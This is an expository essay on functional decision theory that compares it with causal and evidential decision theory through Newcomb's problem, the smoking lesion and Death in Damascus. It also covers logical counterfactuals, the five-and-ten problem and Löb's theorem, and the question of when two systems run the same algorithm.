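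The algorithm can consult a model that contains the algorithm's own output without circularity, because the model needs only a *name* for that output. One can write "the sum of 6288 and 1048" without having added the numbers. The name mentions P and G, which themselves contain the name, so writing it out in full seems to lead to an infinite regress. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this with Stephen Kleene's 1938 theorem, which shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves. The technique, called quining, works even in English. An example is the instruction: write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it reproduces the whole instruction, although it contains a quoted copy of only its first half.

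### Newcomb's problem, step by step

In an FDT agent's graph of Newcomb's problem, the algorithm node has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. The other arrows are the same as in CDT's graph, and the predictor is again right 99% of the time.

She first sets the node to "one box", which makes her take one box. The forecast also matches the node except when the predictor errs, so the box is full with probability 0.99.

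- F(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

She then sets the node to "both boxes". She takes both, and the box is full only if the predictor has made a mistake.

- F(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The first figure is higher, so her algorithm outputs "one box", and a predictor that has followed the same steps has filled the box.

Having worked this out, she is 99% sure that the million is there. She still doesn't switch to two-boxing for the extra $1,000, which is the change of mind that makes one-boxing fail Jeffrey's ratification test. To imagine two-boxing, she has to set the node to "both boxes" again, and the forecast changes with it. Two-boxing is therefore still worth $11,000, however confident she is that she won't do it. She thinks only that her act could not have been different without her algorithm's output being different, and she doesn't believe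 that any signal travels back to the predictor.

An FDT agent may also be unsure which graph is right. Soares and Levinstein have her calculate F on each graph and average the results, weighting each graph by its probability. Suppose she thinks the predictor either modelled her reasoning or only tested her blood. The calculation is the same as for a CDT agent who suspects backward causation. Because the stakes are so unequal, she one-boxes if the probability that the predictor modelled her reasoning is above 1/980.

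### Twins and appointments with Death

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, arrows run to both players' acts from a single node, which represents the output of their shared algorithm. Setting this node to "cooperate" gives the agent $1,000,000 and setting it to "defect" gives her $1,000, so she cooperates even if she doesn't care about her twin's money. Drescher reaches the same result for two players who are not copies, if each solves the problem correctly and knows that the other does too. If cooperating is the correct answer, both will find it, and each can predict the other's choice by solving the problem, just as one can predict a competent person's sum by doing the addition oneself.

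In Death in Damascus, the node determines where she goes and what Death wrote in his book.

- F(stay) = 0, because Death is in Damascus
- F(flee) = −1,000, because Death is in Aleppo and she has paid for the journey

In Death in Damascus, the FDT agent stays in Damascus. Her calculation doesn't depend on what she expects to choose, so it doesn't keep switching between the two cities as CDT's does. She also buys Ahmed's random coin, because setting the node to "buy" means Death can't predict where she will go, and this is worth $499,000 after the fee. In Death on Olympus, she climbs the mountain even though she expects Death to be there, and gets $500 instead of nothing.

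### Why the same rule permits smoking

The simplest graph of the smoking lesion problem has an arrow from the algorithm node to smoking but none to the lesion or the cancer. Let *q* be the probability that the agent does not get cancer, which is the same whichever way she sets the node.

- F(smoke) = 1,000,000*q* + 1,000
- F(refrain) = 1,000,000*q*

She smokes. FDT gives the same figures as CDT here, whereas in Newcomb's problem it gave the same figures as EDT. It uses the same formula in both problems, but only the graph for Newcomb's problem has an arrow from her algorithm to the event worth a million. If she drew an arrow from her algorithm to the cancer, she would give up smoking.

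Yudkowsky and Soares defend the difference by pointing out that the predictor builds a model of her reasoning and a lesion does not. Yudkowsky had also proposed a test that causalists can accept. Suppose a CDT agent could bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, and to abstaining long before any disease appears. She would bind herself to one-boxing, because that would cause the predictor to fill the box, but not to abstaining, because that would do nothing for her health. (Yudkowsky's example is a gene that leads people to chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses.) The test meets Nozick's demand for a relevant difference between the two kinds of case. A causalist can grant this difference, though, and add that it matters only for commitments made early enough for the predictor to detect them.

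The simple graph leaves out why smokers tend to have the lesion. Soares and Levinstein rule out an arrow from the lesion to the algorithm node. A mathematical function with given inputs has one output, and a lesion can no more change it than it can change the sum of 6288 and 1048. However, a lesion can change which function a person runs, or whether her body carries out the result.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the first option. In their full model, people with the lesion value smoking at $1,000 and everyone else values it at −$1. The algorithm has two versions, one for each set of preferences, and the lesion determines which version controls a person's act. Suppose the agent is running the version that values smoking but doesn't know which one she is running, and gives the lesion a probability of *p*. That version's output affects what she does only if she has the lesion, so the expected value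 of smoking is higher by *p* × $1,000, or $200 if *p* is 20%. The probability of the lesion stays at *p* whichever output she considers.

This model requires that the agent not know her own preferences. An FDT node is labelled with its inputs, so an agent who could tell which node was hers would also know whether she had the lesion. Arbital raises this difficulty for a similar case, in which a parasite makes people fond of cats. An agent who knows her own formula should already have inferred whether she has the parasite. FDT permits smoking only in a version of the problem that fits poorly with FDT's own assumptions.

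Other cases also depend on details of the graph that their stories don't specify. In Joyce's Murder Lesion, 20% of people have a lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot a despot but also makes their hands shake, so that they miss. Shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it, and not shooting is worth 0. Soares and Levinstein suppose that some people will shoot and others won't, whatever FDT recommends, and that the rest follow its advice. On their figures, the lesion is no more common among the followers than in the whole population, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 to a follower, and FDT recommends it. They accept that filling in the story differently could change the right answer.

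For Egan's psychopath button, they favour a graph in which being a psychopath means being disposed to do things like pressing the button. An arrow then runs from the node for the algorithm's output to psychopathy, and the agent doesn't press. If psychopathy instead influences people by bypassing their reasoning, the graph has no such arrow. On the figures used earlier, an agent who thinks she has a 2% chance of being a psychopath would then value pressing at 7.8 units and would press.

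### What each theory allows to change

All three theories give the same advice when everything that correlates with an act is an effect of it. Their advice differs in cases such as the following. The table shows whether each agent imagines a fact changing along with her choice.

| Fact | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The forecast in Newcomb's problem** | changes | stays fixed | changes |
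| **Whether a smoker has the lesion** | changes | stays fixed | stays fixed |
| **Termites, once the XOR blackmail letter has come** | changes | stays fixed | stays fixed |
| **Whether the letter came at all** | stays fixed | stays fixed | changes |

EDT and FDT give the same expected utilities in Newcomb's problem but calculate them differently. An EDT agent conditions on her act as evidence about what the predictor saw, so she cannot evaluate taking one box if she is already certain that she will take both. An FDT agent can set the node for her algorithm's output to "one box" no matter how sure she is that it has some other value.

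FDT and EDT can also recommend different choices when the predictor is reliable. Soares and Levinstein describe a predictor that looks only at eye colour, in a population where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. An FDT agent who knows this method takes both, because her algorithm doesn't affect her eye colour. An EDT agent who knows that her eyes are blue also takes both. But if she doesn't know her eye colour, and people with other eye colours usually one-box, one-boxing would be evidence that her eyes aren't blue, so EDT could recommend it.

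Soares and Levinstein also hold that Death's location depends on the agent's algorithm "regardless of the means he employs", as long as he is reliable, even if he only looks her up in an appointment book. This is hard to reconcile with the eye-colour example, where the predictor is also reliable but they draw no arrow to its forecast. Reliability alone therefore can't determine where the arrows go.

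Neither a CDT agent nor an FDT agent pays in XOR blackmail, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had. Suppose the agent has termites and has received the letter. A CDT agent thinks she would still have received it if she had paid, which means that a predictor she believes to be perfect would have made a mistake. An FDT agent thinks the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent nothing. Both imagine something impossible. The CDT agent imagines changing one physical event while the output of her algorithm stays fixed, and the FDT agent imagines changing that output everywhere it has an effect.

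### Whether one-boxers ignore dominance

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the dominance argument just restates CDT's way of evaluating acts. Anyone who compares the acts with the box's contents held fixed has already decided that the contents should stay the same when the act changes. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They argue that every method of imagining alternatives has its own kind of dominance, and that two-boxing makes the agent worse off under FDT's version.

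The dominance principle cannot settle the dispute neutrally, because Nozick restricted it to states that the act doesn't influence, and the dispute is over whether "influence" should include logical dependence.

FDT's rival version of dominance favors one-boxing only if the predictor is perfect. Yudkowsky and Soares define a dominant act as one that is sometimes better and never worse, given the relevant dependences. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has the higher expected value on FDT's assumptions, but it isn't dominant, because two-boxing pays more whenever the prediction is wrong.

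The calculator comparison is also less damaging to CDT than it appears. A cosmic ray can make a calculator display 3159 even though the sum is 7336. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper gives causalists a similar answer about Newcomb's problem. If an outside force unknown to the predictor made a two-boxer take only the opaque box, she would find it empty and get $1,000 less than if she had taken both. This scenario is coherent, and CDT predicts its result correctly. Yudkowsky replies that a person who *tries* one-boxing, with no outside force, will find the million, as his theory predicts. A causalist can point out that anyone who decides to try it was already disposed to do so when the predictor examined her.

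Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. He accepts that most one-boxers leave with $1 million and most two-boxers with $1,000, but he still thinks two-boxing is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000. The reply on dominance gives him no reason to change his mind unless he already accepts that the forecast should vary with the choice.

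### Whether anyone controls a function

FDT can seem to assume that people have impossible powers. An agent can control her arm, but the output of a mathematical function was fixed before she was born, so she seems deluded if she acts as though she could choose it.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that CDT is in the same position in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature allow the agent only one act. Causalists still have her compare several acts and choose the best. If comparing acts makes sense when only one is physically possible, Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why comparing outputs shouldn't make sense when only one is logically possible. Drescher thinks both doubts come from the same mistaken intuition that there is no point in acting for the sake of something that cannot be altered.

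Arbital adds that an FDT agent needs no false beliefs. She agrees that her choice doesn't cause the box to be full, but one-boxes because of a different calculation. Arbital also argues that a CDT agent can have false expectations about her payoff. If two-thirds of people one-box, a CDT agent who hasn't yet predicted her own choice may value two-boxing at about $667,667. She then takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Causalists can fix this by having her update on her own decision, which lowers her estimate to what she receives. In Damascus, however, her estimates remain far too high even after this update.

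The comparison with determinism answers the objection that the output is already fixed, because that objection alone would also rule out ordinary choice. Ahmed's bet on the past strengthens this answer by showing that causalists also lack an easy account of choice under determinism. But the two cases are not fully alike. A deterministic agent's other possible acts conflict with the past or the laws, but either could have been different without contradiction. Researchers can also use randomised trials to test a causal graph's predictions about acts, but they can't run a trial in which a function returns a value that it doesn't have. An FDT agent may be entitled to imagine a different output, but she can't test by experiment what else would change with it.

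## Supposing that an algorithm gave an output it cannot give

To evaluate two-boxing, an FDT agent supposes that her algorithm outputs "both boxes". If it actually outputs "one box", her supposition is impossible, because an algorithm run on fixed inputs has only one output, just as 6288 + 1048 has only one value. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. A counterpossible about what a particular program or function would have output is a logical counterfactual.

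An FDT agent needs a logical counterfactual for every option except the one she takes. Soares and Levinstein accept that a full specification of FDT requires non-trivial logical counterfactuals, but on the standard account of conditionals, all logical counterfactuals are trivially true.

### If anything at all would follow

Lewis and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed the standard account of such conditionals around 1970. To find out whether "if she had left at noon, she would have caught the train" is true, one looks at the possible worlds where she leaves at noon, picks those most like the actual world, and checks whether she catches the train in them.

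Lewis counted a conditional as true when its "if" clause is impossible, because there are then no possible worlds to check in which the clause holds. "Every unicorn in this room is asleep" is true of a room without unicorns for much the same reason. So if an agent's algorithm cannot output "both boxes", it is true that if it had done so, the opaque box would have been empty. It is equally true that the box would have contained a million dollars and, as Schwarz adds in *On Functional Decision Theory*, that it would have contained a round square.

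Schwarz points out that mathematicians reason in much this way when they prove something by contradiction. If there were a largest prime, one could multiply all the primes together and add 1, and it would follow that there was a larger prime. Mathematicians accept whatever they can derive from the supposition, including the contradiction that refutes it.

Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* turns this into an argument against FDT. Suppose an agent can do *a* or *b*, and *a* has the better outcome, so FDT outputs *a*. To evaluate *b*, the agent supposes that her function outputs *b*. That is logically false, so classical logic lets her derive anything from it, including that *b* would have a better outcome than *a*. FDT should therefore output *b*, which contradicts the starting point.

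The argument relies on Barnett's own definition of subjunctive dependence, which counts every logical consequence of an output as depending on it. An agent who uses a graph derives far fewer consequences. When she sets a node, she discards the equation that gave its true value and recalculates only what lies downstream, so she never uses the true value and the false one together. This avoids the contradiction, but only if the graph already has the right arrows.

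### Taking $5 instead of $10

The five-and-ten problem shows what can happen to a program that relies on logic without such a graph. The program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is meant to get as much money as possible. It has its own source code and a description of its surroundings, and it looks for proofs of sentences of this form:

- If the program takes the $5, it gets *x* dollars, and if it takes the $10, it gets *y* dollars.

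When it finds a proof of such a sentence, it takes the bill with the higher figure. If it finds none within some limit on length, it takes the $10. (Programs that act on proofs are an established research subject. transhumanist_atom_understander, in *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search*, discusses a tournament in which such programs played the prisoner's dilemma.)

In formal logic, a simple "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. If the program takes the $5, it is therefore true that "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". Call the following sentence S:

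- If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.

Suppose the program looks for a proof of S before it looks for proofs of any competing sentence. Then one can argue as follows.

1. Suppose S has a proof within the limit.
2. The program finds the proof, compares $5 with $0, and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
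4. So if S has a proof, S is true.

This doesn't yet show that S has a proof. The missing step is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal theory that can handle ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. If such a theory proves "if P has a proof, then P", it also proves P. So unless the theory proves a sentence, it can't prove that a proof of that sentence could be trusted.

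Löb's proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P". Suppose L has a proof. Then the theory proves that if L has a proof, then P. It can also check the proof of L, so it proves that L has one, and therefore it proves P. By assumption, if P has a proof, then P. So if L has a proof, then P. This is equivalent to L, so the theory has now proved L. It can also prove that L has a proof, so it proves P.

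The program's theory can carry out the four steps about S, so by Löb's theorem it proves S. (A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length applies if the program's limit is high enough.) The program finds the proof and takes the $5. It has made no logical mistake. S is true, but only because the program acted on it. An EDT agent who was certain she would take $1 instead of $100 also made her own belief come true, but unlike the program, she had to start with that strange belief.

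The program's choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs. If it first finds a proof of the sensible sentence, that the $5 bill yields $5 and the $10 bill yields $10, it takes the $10. S is then false, so a theory that proves only truths cannot prove it.

A known patch removes the dependence on order. Before doing anything else, the program looks for a proof that it *won't* take a particular bill, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that bill. Given the program's description of its surroundings, it is easy to prove that taking the $10 yields $10. A proof of S would show that taking it yields nothing. Together, these would prove that the program doesn't take the $10. The patched program would then take it, so the theory would have proved something false. Therefore, if the theory proves only truths, S has no proof.

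The patch works because the description includes the value of each bill. The patch stops the program from proving that it will reject an option, but it doesn't determine what else would be different if the program took that option, which is the disputed question in Newcomb's problem.

### A robot that simulates itself

transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*, puts the same sophistry into a story. A delivery robot in the asteroid belt guarantees the shortest route, but its pizza takes an hour to arrive. The customer sues, with a simulation showing that another route would have taken 15 minutes. The robot replies that the other route would have taken six hours. It dismisses the customer's simulation as too limited because it covers only the pizza's flight. A full simulation of the station would include the robot's own programming, and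 since the robot is deterministic, no accurate simulation could ever show it choosing the other route.

The judge accepts the flight simulation and orders a refund. Other robots have all tried the full simulation. Each robot's simulated self started a simulation, in which another simulated self did the same, until the program ran out of memory.

The flight simulation takes a launch velocity as its input and leaves out the process that chooses it, much as do(A) cuts an act off from its causes. The simulation is enough for a pizza because nothing that affects the flight depends on how the robot picks a route. But Newcomb's predictor has studied the agent's decision process. If the agent's model leaves that process out, she must still decide whether to let the prediction vary with her choice.

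Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty with logical counterfactuals as "technical rather than philosophical". They think people can already reason sensibly about what would follow from a different output without a formal account of how they do it. Barnett grants this for the sake of argument and notes that causation has no agreed definition either, which few philosophers hold against CDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that CDT faces the same difficulty when the agent is deterministic. Soares and Fallenstein add that CDT needs a graph in which the act is a single node. An accurate description of a machine would contain only transistors and other parts, so someone has to decide where "the act" is. They give the example of a machine that might overheat, where some actions take more computation than others. A graph without the transistors may not represent the heat.

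CDT has a milder version of this problem, because a different act would conflict with the past or the laws of nature, not with arithmetic as a different output would.

### Worlds with different arithmetic

People seem to make sense of some counterpossibles. The philosopher Daniel Nolan pointed out in 1997 that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. Squaring the circle is impossible, but that conditional seems true, and the claim that the children would have been delighted seems false.

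Nolan and others therefore add impossible worlds to the standard account. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* lists this among several theories of counterpossibles, and argues that a lack of possible worlds to check is not reason enough alone to give up on FDT. An agent can consider the most similar world where her algorithm outputs "both boxes", even if that world is impossible, and work out what is in the opaque box there.

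In the Hobbes example, the impossibility has no bearing on the children, so any reasonable measure of similarity gives the same answer. In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on the measure. Suppose the algorithm actually outputs "one box". In one impossible world, it outputs "both boxes" wherever it runs, including inside the predictor, and the opaque box is empty. In another, it outputs "both boxes" when the agent runs it and "one box" when the predictor does, and the opaque box still contains the million. The first world preserves the principle that the same computation gives the same result, while the second preserves more of what actually happened before the agent chose. FDT's advice is correct only if the first counts as more similar to the actual world, and a two-boxer can rank them the other way.

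The same problem arises in arithmetic. If 6288 + 1048 had been 3159, would 6288 + 1049 have been 3160 or 7337? *On Functional Decision Theory* raises this question about FDT itself. Suppose FDT outputs B in one decision problem and B′ in another. An agent who supposes that it outputs A in the first needs to know whether it still outputs B′ in the second. If it doesn't, she may choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in the other.

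### Drawing arrows between mathematical facts

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a causal graph with added nodes for the results of computations. Kocurek says that some philosophers have similarly extended causal models to represent how one necessary fact explains another. For two calculators doing the same sum, hardly anyone would dispute a graph in which the sum determines both displays.

*Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* tries to build such graphs in general, with a node for each proposition and an arrow for each inference. It presents this as a starting point that does not work as it stands, partly because the same proposition can be inferred in many ways. In one of Pearl's models, each variable has a single equation, so deleting that equation leaves the variable free. But suppose someone deletes the usual calculation of 6288 + 1048 and sets the result to 3159. She can still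 get 7336 by adding the numbers in the other order, or by adding 6288 + 1000 and then 48. To make the new value hold, she would have to block every way of deriving the old one, which would soon remove most of arithmetic.

This is why drawing the graph by hand works better than deriving it from mathematics. A person who draws it for two calculators leaves out nearly every fact about addition. Kocurek suggests developing graphs for particular applications, perhaps by having AI systems learn which graphs lead to the most utility in typical situations. That could produce useful graphs, but the learning process would need a way to score the options a system didn't take, and disputes about Newcomb's problem are largely about how to score those options.

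### Being uncertain about one's own output

An agent who hasn't finished deliberating doesn't know which outputs are impossible. She can treat her output as unknown and ask how likely the box is to be full given that her algorithm outputs "one box". This is EDT with the agent's algorithm in place of her act. It requires a way to assign probabilities under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about logical and mathematical claims that she hasn't yet settled.

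Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, can do this, but ordinary probability theory can't. It works like a market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is proved, and the share's price serves as the sentence's probability. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader using an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. For example, a logical inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a very distant digit of π is a 7, long before it can calculate that digit. Otherwise, a trader could profit by betting on many such digits.

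Logical induction gives sensible probabilities to outputs the agent has yet to work out, but it constrains probabilities conditional on an output she never produces much less. A bet that "if the program takes the $10, it gets nothing" is cancelled whenever the program takes the $5. If the price of that bet starts absurdly high and the program always takes the $5 as a result, nobody makes money by correcting the price. The five-and-ten problem then arises even without Löb's theorem.

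One remedy is to make the program try each option at random on rare occasions, so that it soon learns the $10 bill is worth $10. But random trials can mislead it about predictors. Suppose a program normally two-boxes, and a predictor knows its normal choice but can't foresee the random trials. Whenever a trial makes the program take one box, the box is empty. The program learns that one-boxing pays nothing and continues to two-box, although a program that normally one-boxed would find the million. In the trials, something other than the program's usual reasoning makes the choice, as the cosmic ray did in the objection to EDT.

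### "My algorithm" as whatever algorithm the agent has

Kocurek argues that most agents don't need to suppose anything impossible. In Newcomb's problem, "the number of boxes on the table could have been three" is false if it is about the number two, but true if it is about however many boxes there are. "My algorithm outputs 'both boxes'" is ambiguous in the same way. It is impossible if it is about the particular function the agent uses and that function outputs "one box", but possible if it is about whatever algorithm she has, since she might have had a different one.

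Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks FDT's defenders can get the results they want by supposing that the agent used a different algorithm, which is an ordinary possibility. If she had been using an algorithm that outputs "both boxes", a reliable predictor would have noticed and left the opaque box empty, so she should take one box. She should still smoke in the smoking lesion problem and stay in Damascus in the Death in Damascus problem. Schwarz had already asked why the supposition couldn't be just "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Barnett also prefers that supposition, and uses it to build a version of CDT in which the predictor's forecast is an effect of the agent's policy.

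The ordinary reading also suits people better because they don't know their own algorithms. An agent who is unsure which function she runs should take that uncertainty into account, which she can't do by asking about only one function.

According to Kocurek, given some modest further assumptions, the two readings are equivalent if the agent satisfies a condition he calls Counterfactual Robustness. She must be certain that she would still have her actual algorithm even if her algorithm had output something else. This is a strange thing to be certain of, because she must disregard every possible world where she has a different algorithm with a different output, and consider only impossible worlds where the same algorithm gives a different output. Kocurek mentions people who might come close to this certainty, such as a patient after years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or a decision theorist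 who is sure of following one theory whatever it recommends.

An AI system that can read its own source code is a more realistic case, and FDT was developed with such systems in mind. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes a robot that learns its source code while still believing that it can choose between X and Y. It chooses X, later simulates the code on the same observations, and gets X. If the robot then asks what would have happened if it had chosen Y, it can suppose that it had different code, but then it is no longer asking about the code it knows it has.

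On Kocurek's reading, FDT may also lose some of its distinctive advice. Suppose two strangers on opposite sides of the universe developed independently but happen to run the same algorithm. If one of them had had a different algorithm, the other would presumably still have had the original one, so on the ordinary reading neither has FDT's reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. On the reading that supposes an impossibility, a different output for their shared function would change both choices. Barnett has cooperators hold constant that the players use the same decision function, whichever function that is. This restores cooperation, but the strangers have no common history to explain why their algorithms would change together. The ordinary reading is better justified for twins copied from one original, because a difference in the original would have carried over to both.

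### Probabilities after an impossible supposition

Schwarz has a more technical worry about agents who do know their algorithms. If an agent's algorithm outputs "one box" and she supposes that it outputs "both boxes", she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, since she could hardly calculate expected utilities while doubting whether 0 = 1. But basic arithmetic entails that her algorithm does *not* output "both boxes". She is then certain of basic arithmetic and also of something it rules out, which the rules of probability forbid. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that they can support FDT by adapting a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected utility from simpler principles of rational preference. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something.

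The simplest case is supposing a contradiction, "A and not-A". The agent should then give probability 1 to both A and not-A, but their probabilities must sum to 1.

Kocurek answers that this confuses the "not" of the theorist describing the agent with the "not" in the agent's own thinking. Some logicians, called intuitionists, don't accept that every statement is either true or not true. A theorist can give coherent probabilities to an intuitionist who isn't certain of "A or not-A", in her sense of "not". Likewise, an agent who supposes "A and not-A" can give probability 1 to both A and her own "not-A", while the theorist gives probability 0 to the claim that she is wrong about A in the classical sense. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* also concludes that an axiomatic version of FDT would have to strictly separate the mathematics in its alternative models from actual mathematics.

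This answers Schwarz's objection as far as coherence goes. Kocurek goes further and treats counterpossible reasoning as a temporary change in what the agent's words mean. The agent can then find out what would follow from an impossibility by exploring other interpretations of it. But there are many interpretations on which "my algorithm outputs 'both boxes'" is true, and the predictor has left the box empty on some of them and filled it on others. Kocurek says that only "reasonable" interpretations count and that context determines which these are, and he admits that the problem lingers "in a sense". A two-boxer can accept everything he says about the word "not" and still disagree about which interpretations are reasonable.

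### The cat-belling objection

In *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (2026), the researcher Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata, argues that there is nothing for a theory of logical counterfactuals to discover. The title refers to the fable in which mice agree to hang a bell on the cat, a plan that would work if any mouse could carry it out.

She defines a computational logical counterfactual as the supposition that a particular program behaves differently from how it actually does, for example that it returns one value when it actually returns another. A consistent mathematical theory that can prove the result of any computation that finishes, such as standard arithmetic or set theory, already proves the actual value, so adding the supposition makes the theory inconsistent. Avoiding this requires removing something from the theory, but the theory doesn't determine what to remove.

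jessicata argues that the problem is at least difficult and philosophical, and she points out that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to agree with her in places. They describe the difficulty as technical, but elsewhere they call working out what depends on what "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and aren't sure that Pearl's framework can solve it. Her own view is stronger. She thinks that computational logical counterfactuals do not exist, that FDT needs them, and that FDT is therefore ill-defined and nobody can adequately formalise it.

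The weaker claim seems right, because each remedy depends on a choice that the mathematics doesn't settle, whether of a ranking of impossible worlds, a set of arrows or a list of reasonable interpretations. The stronger claim, that no choice could be correct, is harder to show. Ordinary counterfactuals also depend on judgements of similarity that physics doesn't settle, as the dispute about whether to hold fixed the past or the laws showed, yet most people think that many of these counterfactuals are true. But people largely agree about the counterfactuals involving trains and pizzas, whereas they disagree about the conditional that FDT needs in Newcomb's problem.

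Her objection applies only to FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares formulated it. She sets aside theories that condition on the agent's output as evidence, and an agent who uses Kocurek's ordinary reading doesn't suppose that any program behaves differently from how it does. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes a version of FDT that ignores logical counterfactuals. But an agent that knows its own code and has calculated its own output must set aside something it knows to treat that output as unknown or to suppose that its code was different. Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT largely for such agents.

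## Deciding which systems run the same algorithm

A sound theory of logical counterfactuals would let an FDT agent work out what would follow if her algorithm gave a different output, but she would still have to know which things in the world run or model that algorithm. She can't learn this just from other systems' inputs and outputs.

Some electronic gates have two inputs and output a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If high voltage stands for "true", such a gate computes "and". If low voltage stands for "true", the output is true whenever at least one input is, so the same gate computes "or". Which of the two it computes depends on what people use the voltages to represent, so a complete record of the voltages would not be enough to tell.

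In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill uses two calculators to argue that whether two systems run the same algorithm can depend on how their outputs are interpreted. One is an ordinary calculator. The other, from a foreign land, shows a minus sign whenever the first would not, and omits it whenever the first would show one. If the minus sign has its usual meaning there, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, which is a different algorithm. If people there write positive numbers with a minus sign, the two calculators run the same algorithm and display the result in different notation. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which interpretation is right. The same would hold for a predictor's simulation of an agent, so functional decision theory's advice would depend on an arbitrary choice about how to interpret the simulation.

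One reader replied that the calculators' outputs match under a relabelling, which is all an agent needs. If the first displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the second displays –7336, whatever the minus sign means abroad. Similarly, it doesn't matter if a simulation of the agent answers in French. The relabelling can even reverse the choice. An agent whose twin always does the opposite of what she does should defect, because the twin then cooperates.

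This deals with the calculators, but it counts too many systems as running the same algorithm. With enough freedom to relabel, one can pair an agent's two possible outputs with almost any event that has two outcomes. MacAskill worries that some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, so that the agent would have to imagine the economy changing with her choice. A reader of a later critique suggests solving this with the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation, which requires a system's parts to change state in the pattern the program prescribes, including for inputs the system never receives. The economy would almost certainly fail this test, but a good predictor that reaches the agent's conclusion through a shorter computation might fail it too.

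### One function, many algorithms

Computer scientists have a similar difficulty with programs, even when nobody disputes what the symbols mean. Quicksort and mergesort, two standard ways of sorting a list, always give the same result. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* counts them as different algorithms, but says that whether two programs are essentially the same is "really a subjective decision".

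Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise rule captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". They give the example of Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 48 and 18, a version that uses division finds the answer, 6, in three steps, while one that uses repeated subtraction takes four. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two. Blass and colleagues also describe series of tiny changes that turn one algorithm into a quite different one, with no obvious point where it stops being the same.

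Running the same algorithm may be a matter of degree. *A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) defines a distance between two such programs. A series of rewriting rules turns one program into the other, and each rule must preserve what every program computes. The distance is the complexity of the most complicated rule needed. Doubrovinski proves that, for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no procedure can estimate this distance even roughly, not even one that can always tell whether a program will eventually stop.

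FDT avoids part of this problem, because Soares and Levinstein require only that two systems compute the same mathematical *function*, even if they use different algorithms. But no general method can determine whether two programs compute the same function, and a predictor's model of a person will rarely compute exactly the function that the person does.

### Two predictors with the same record

A predictor may not model the agent's reasoning at all. It might only ask where she is from, if Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT recommends two-boxing in most Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of one-boxing was much of the reason for developing FDT. *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* presumes that most readers of LessWrong, a forum where FDT is popular, would one-box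 even if the predictor only looked at a gene.

MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. He imagines a series of cases, beginning with one where a physical trait affects both the agent's choice and the money, and ending with one where a predictor models her reasoning. Somewhere in between, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, gives a sharper version. The opaque box holds $3,000 or nothing, and the other box holds $1,000. Carriers of a certain gene take both boxes and everyone else takes one, except in 0.1% of cases. One predictor reads the gene, which makes it 99.9% accurate. Another simulates the agent and is wrong about exactly the same people, so the two always make the same forecast.

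With either predictor, the opaque box is 99.9% likely to be full if the agent takes one box and 0.1% likely if she takes both, so EDT recommends one-boxing. FDT appears to treat the two predictors differently. If *q* is the chance that she lacks the gene, FDT's values are as follows.

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **The predictor simulates her** | $2,997 | $1,003 |
| **The predictor reads her gene** | $3,000 × *q* | $3,000 × *q* + $1,000 |

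Bentham's Bulldog thinks it obvious that if two predictors always give the same forecast, an agent should make the same choice with either one. Suppose both are running, and whichever sends its signal first determines what goes in the box. The signals agree, so their order doesn't affect the contents, yet FDT's advice seems to depend on it.

Defenders of FDT reply that a changed decision would change the simulator's prediction but not the gene-reader's. Suppose a carrier of the gene reads an argument for one-boxing and is convinced. She still has the gene, so the gene-reader leaves the box empty. A simulation of her reasoning would have included the argument's effect on her, so the simulator would have predicted one-boxing and filled the box.

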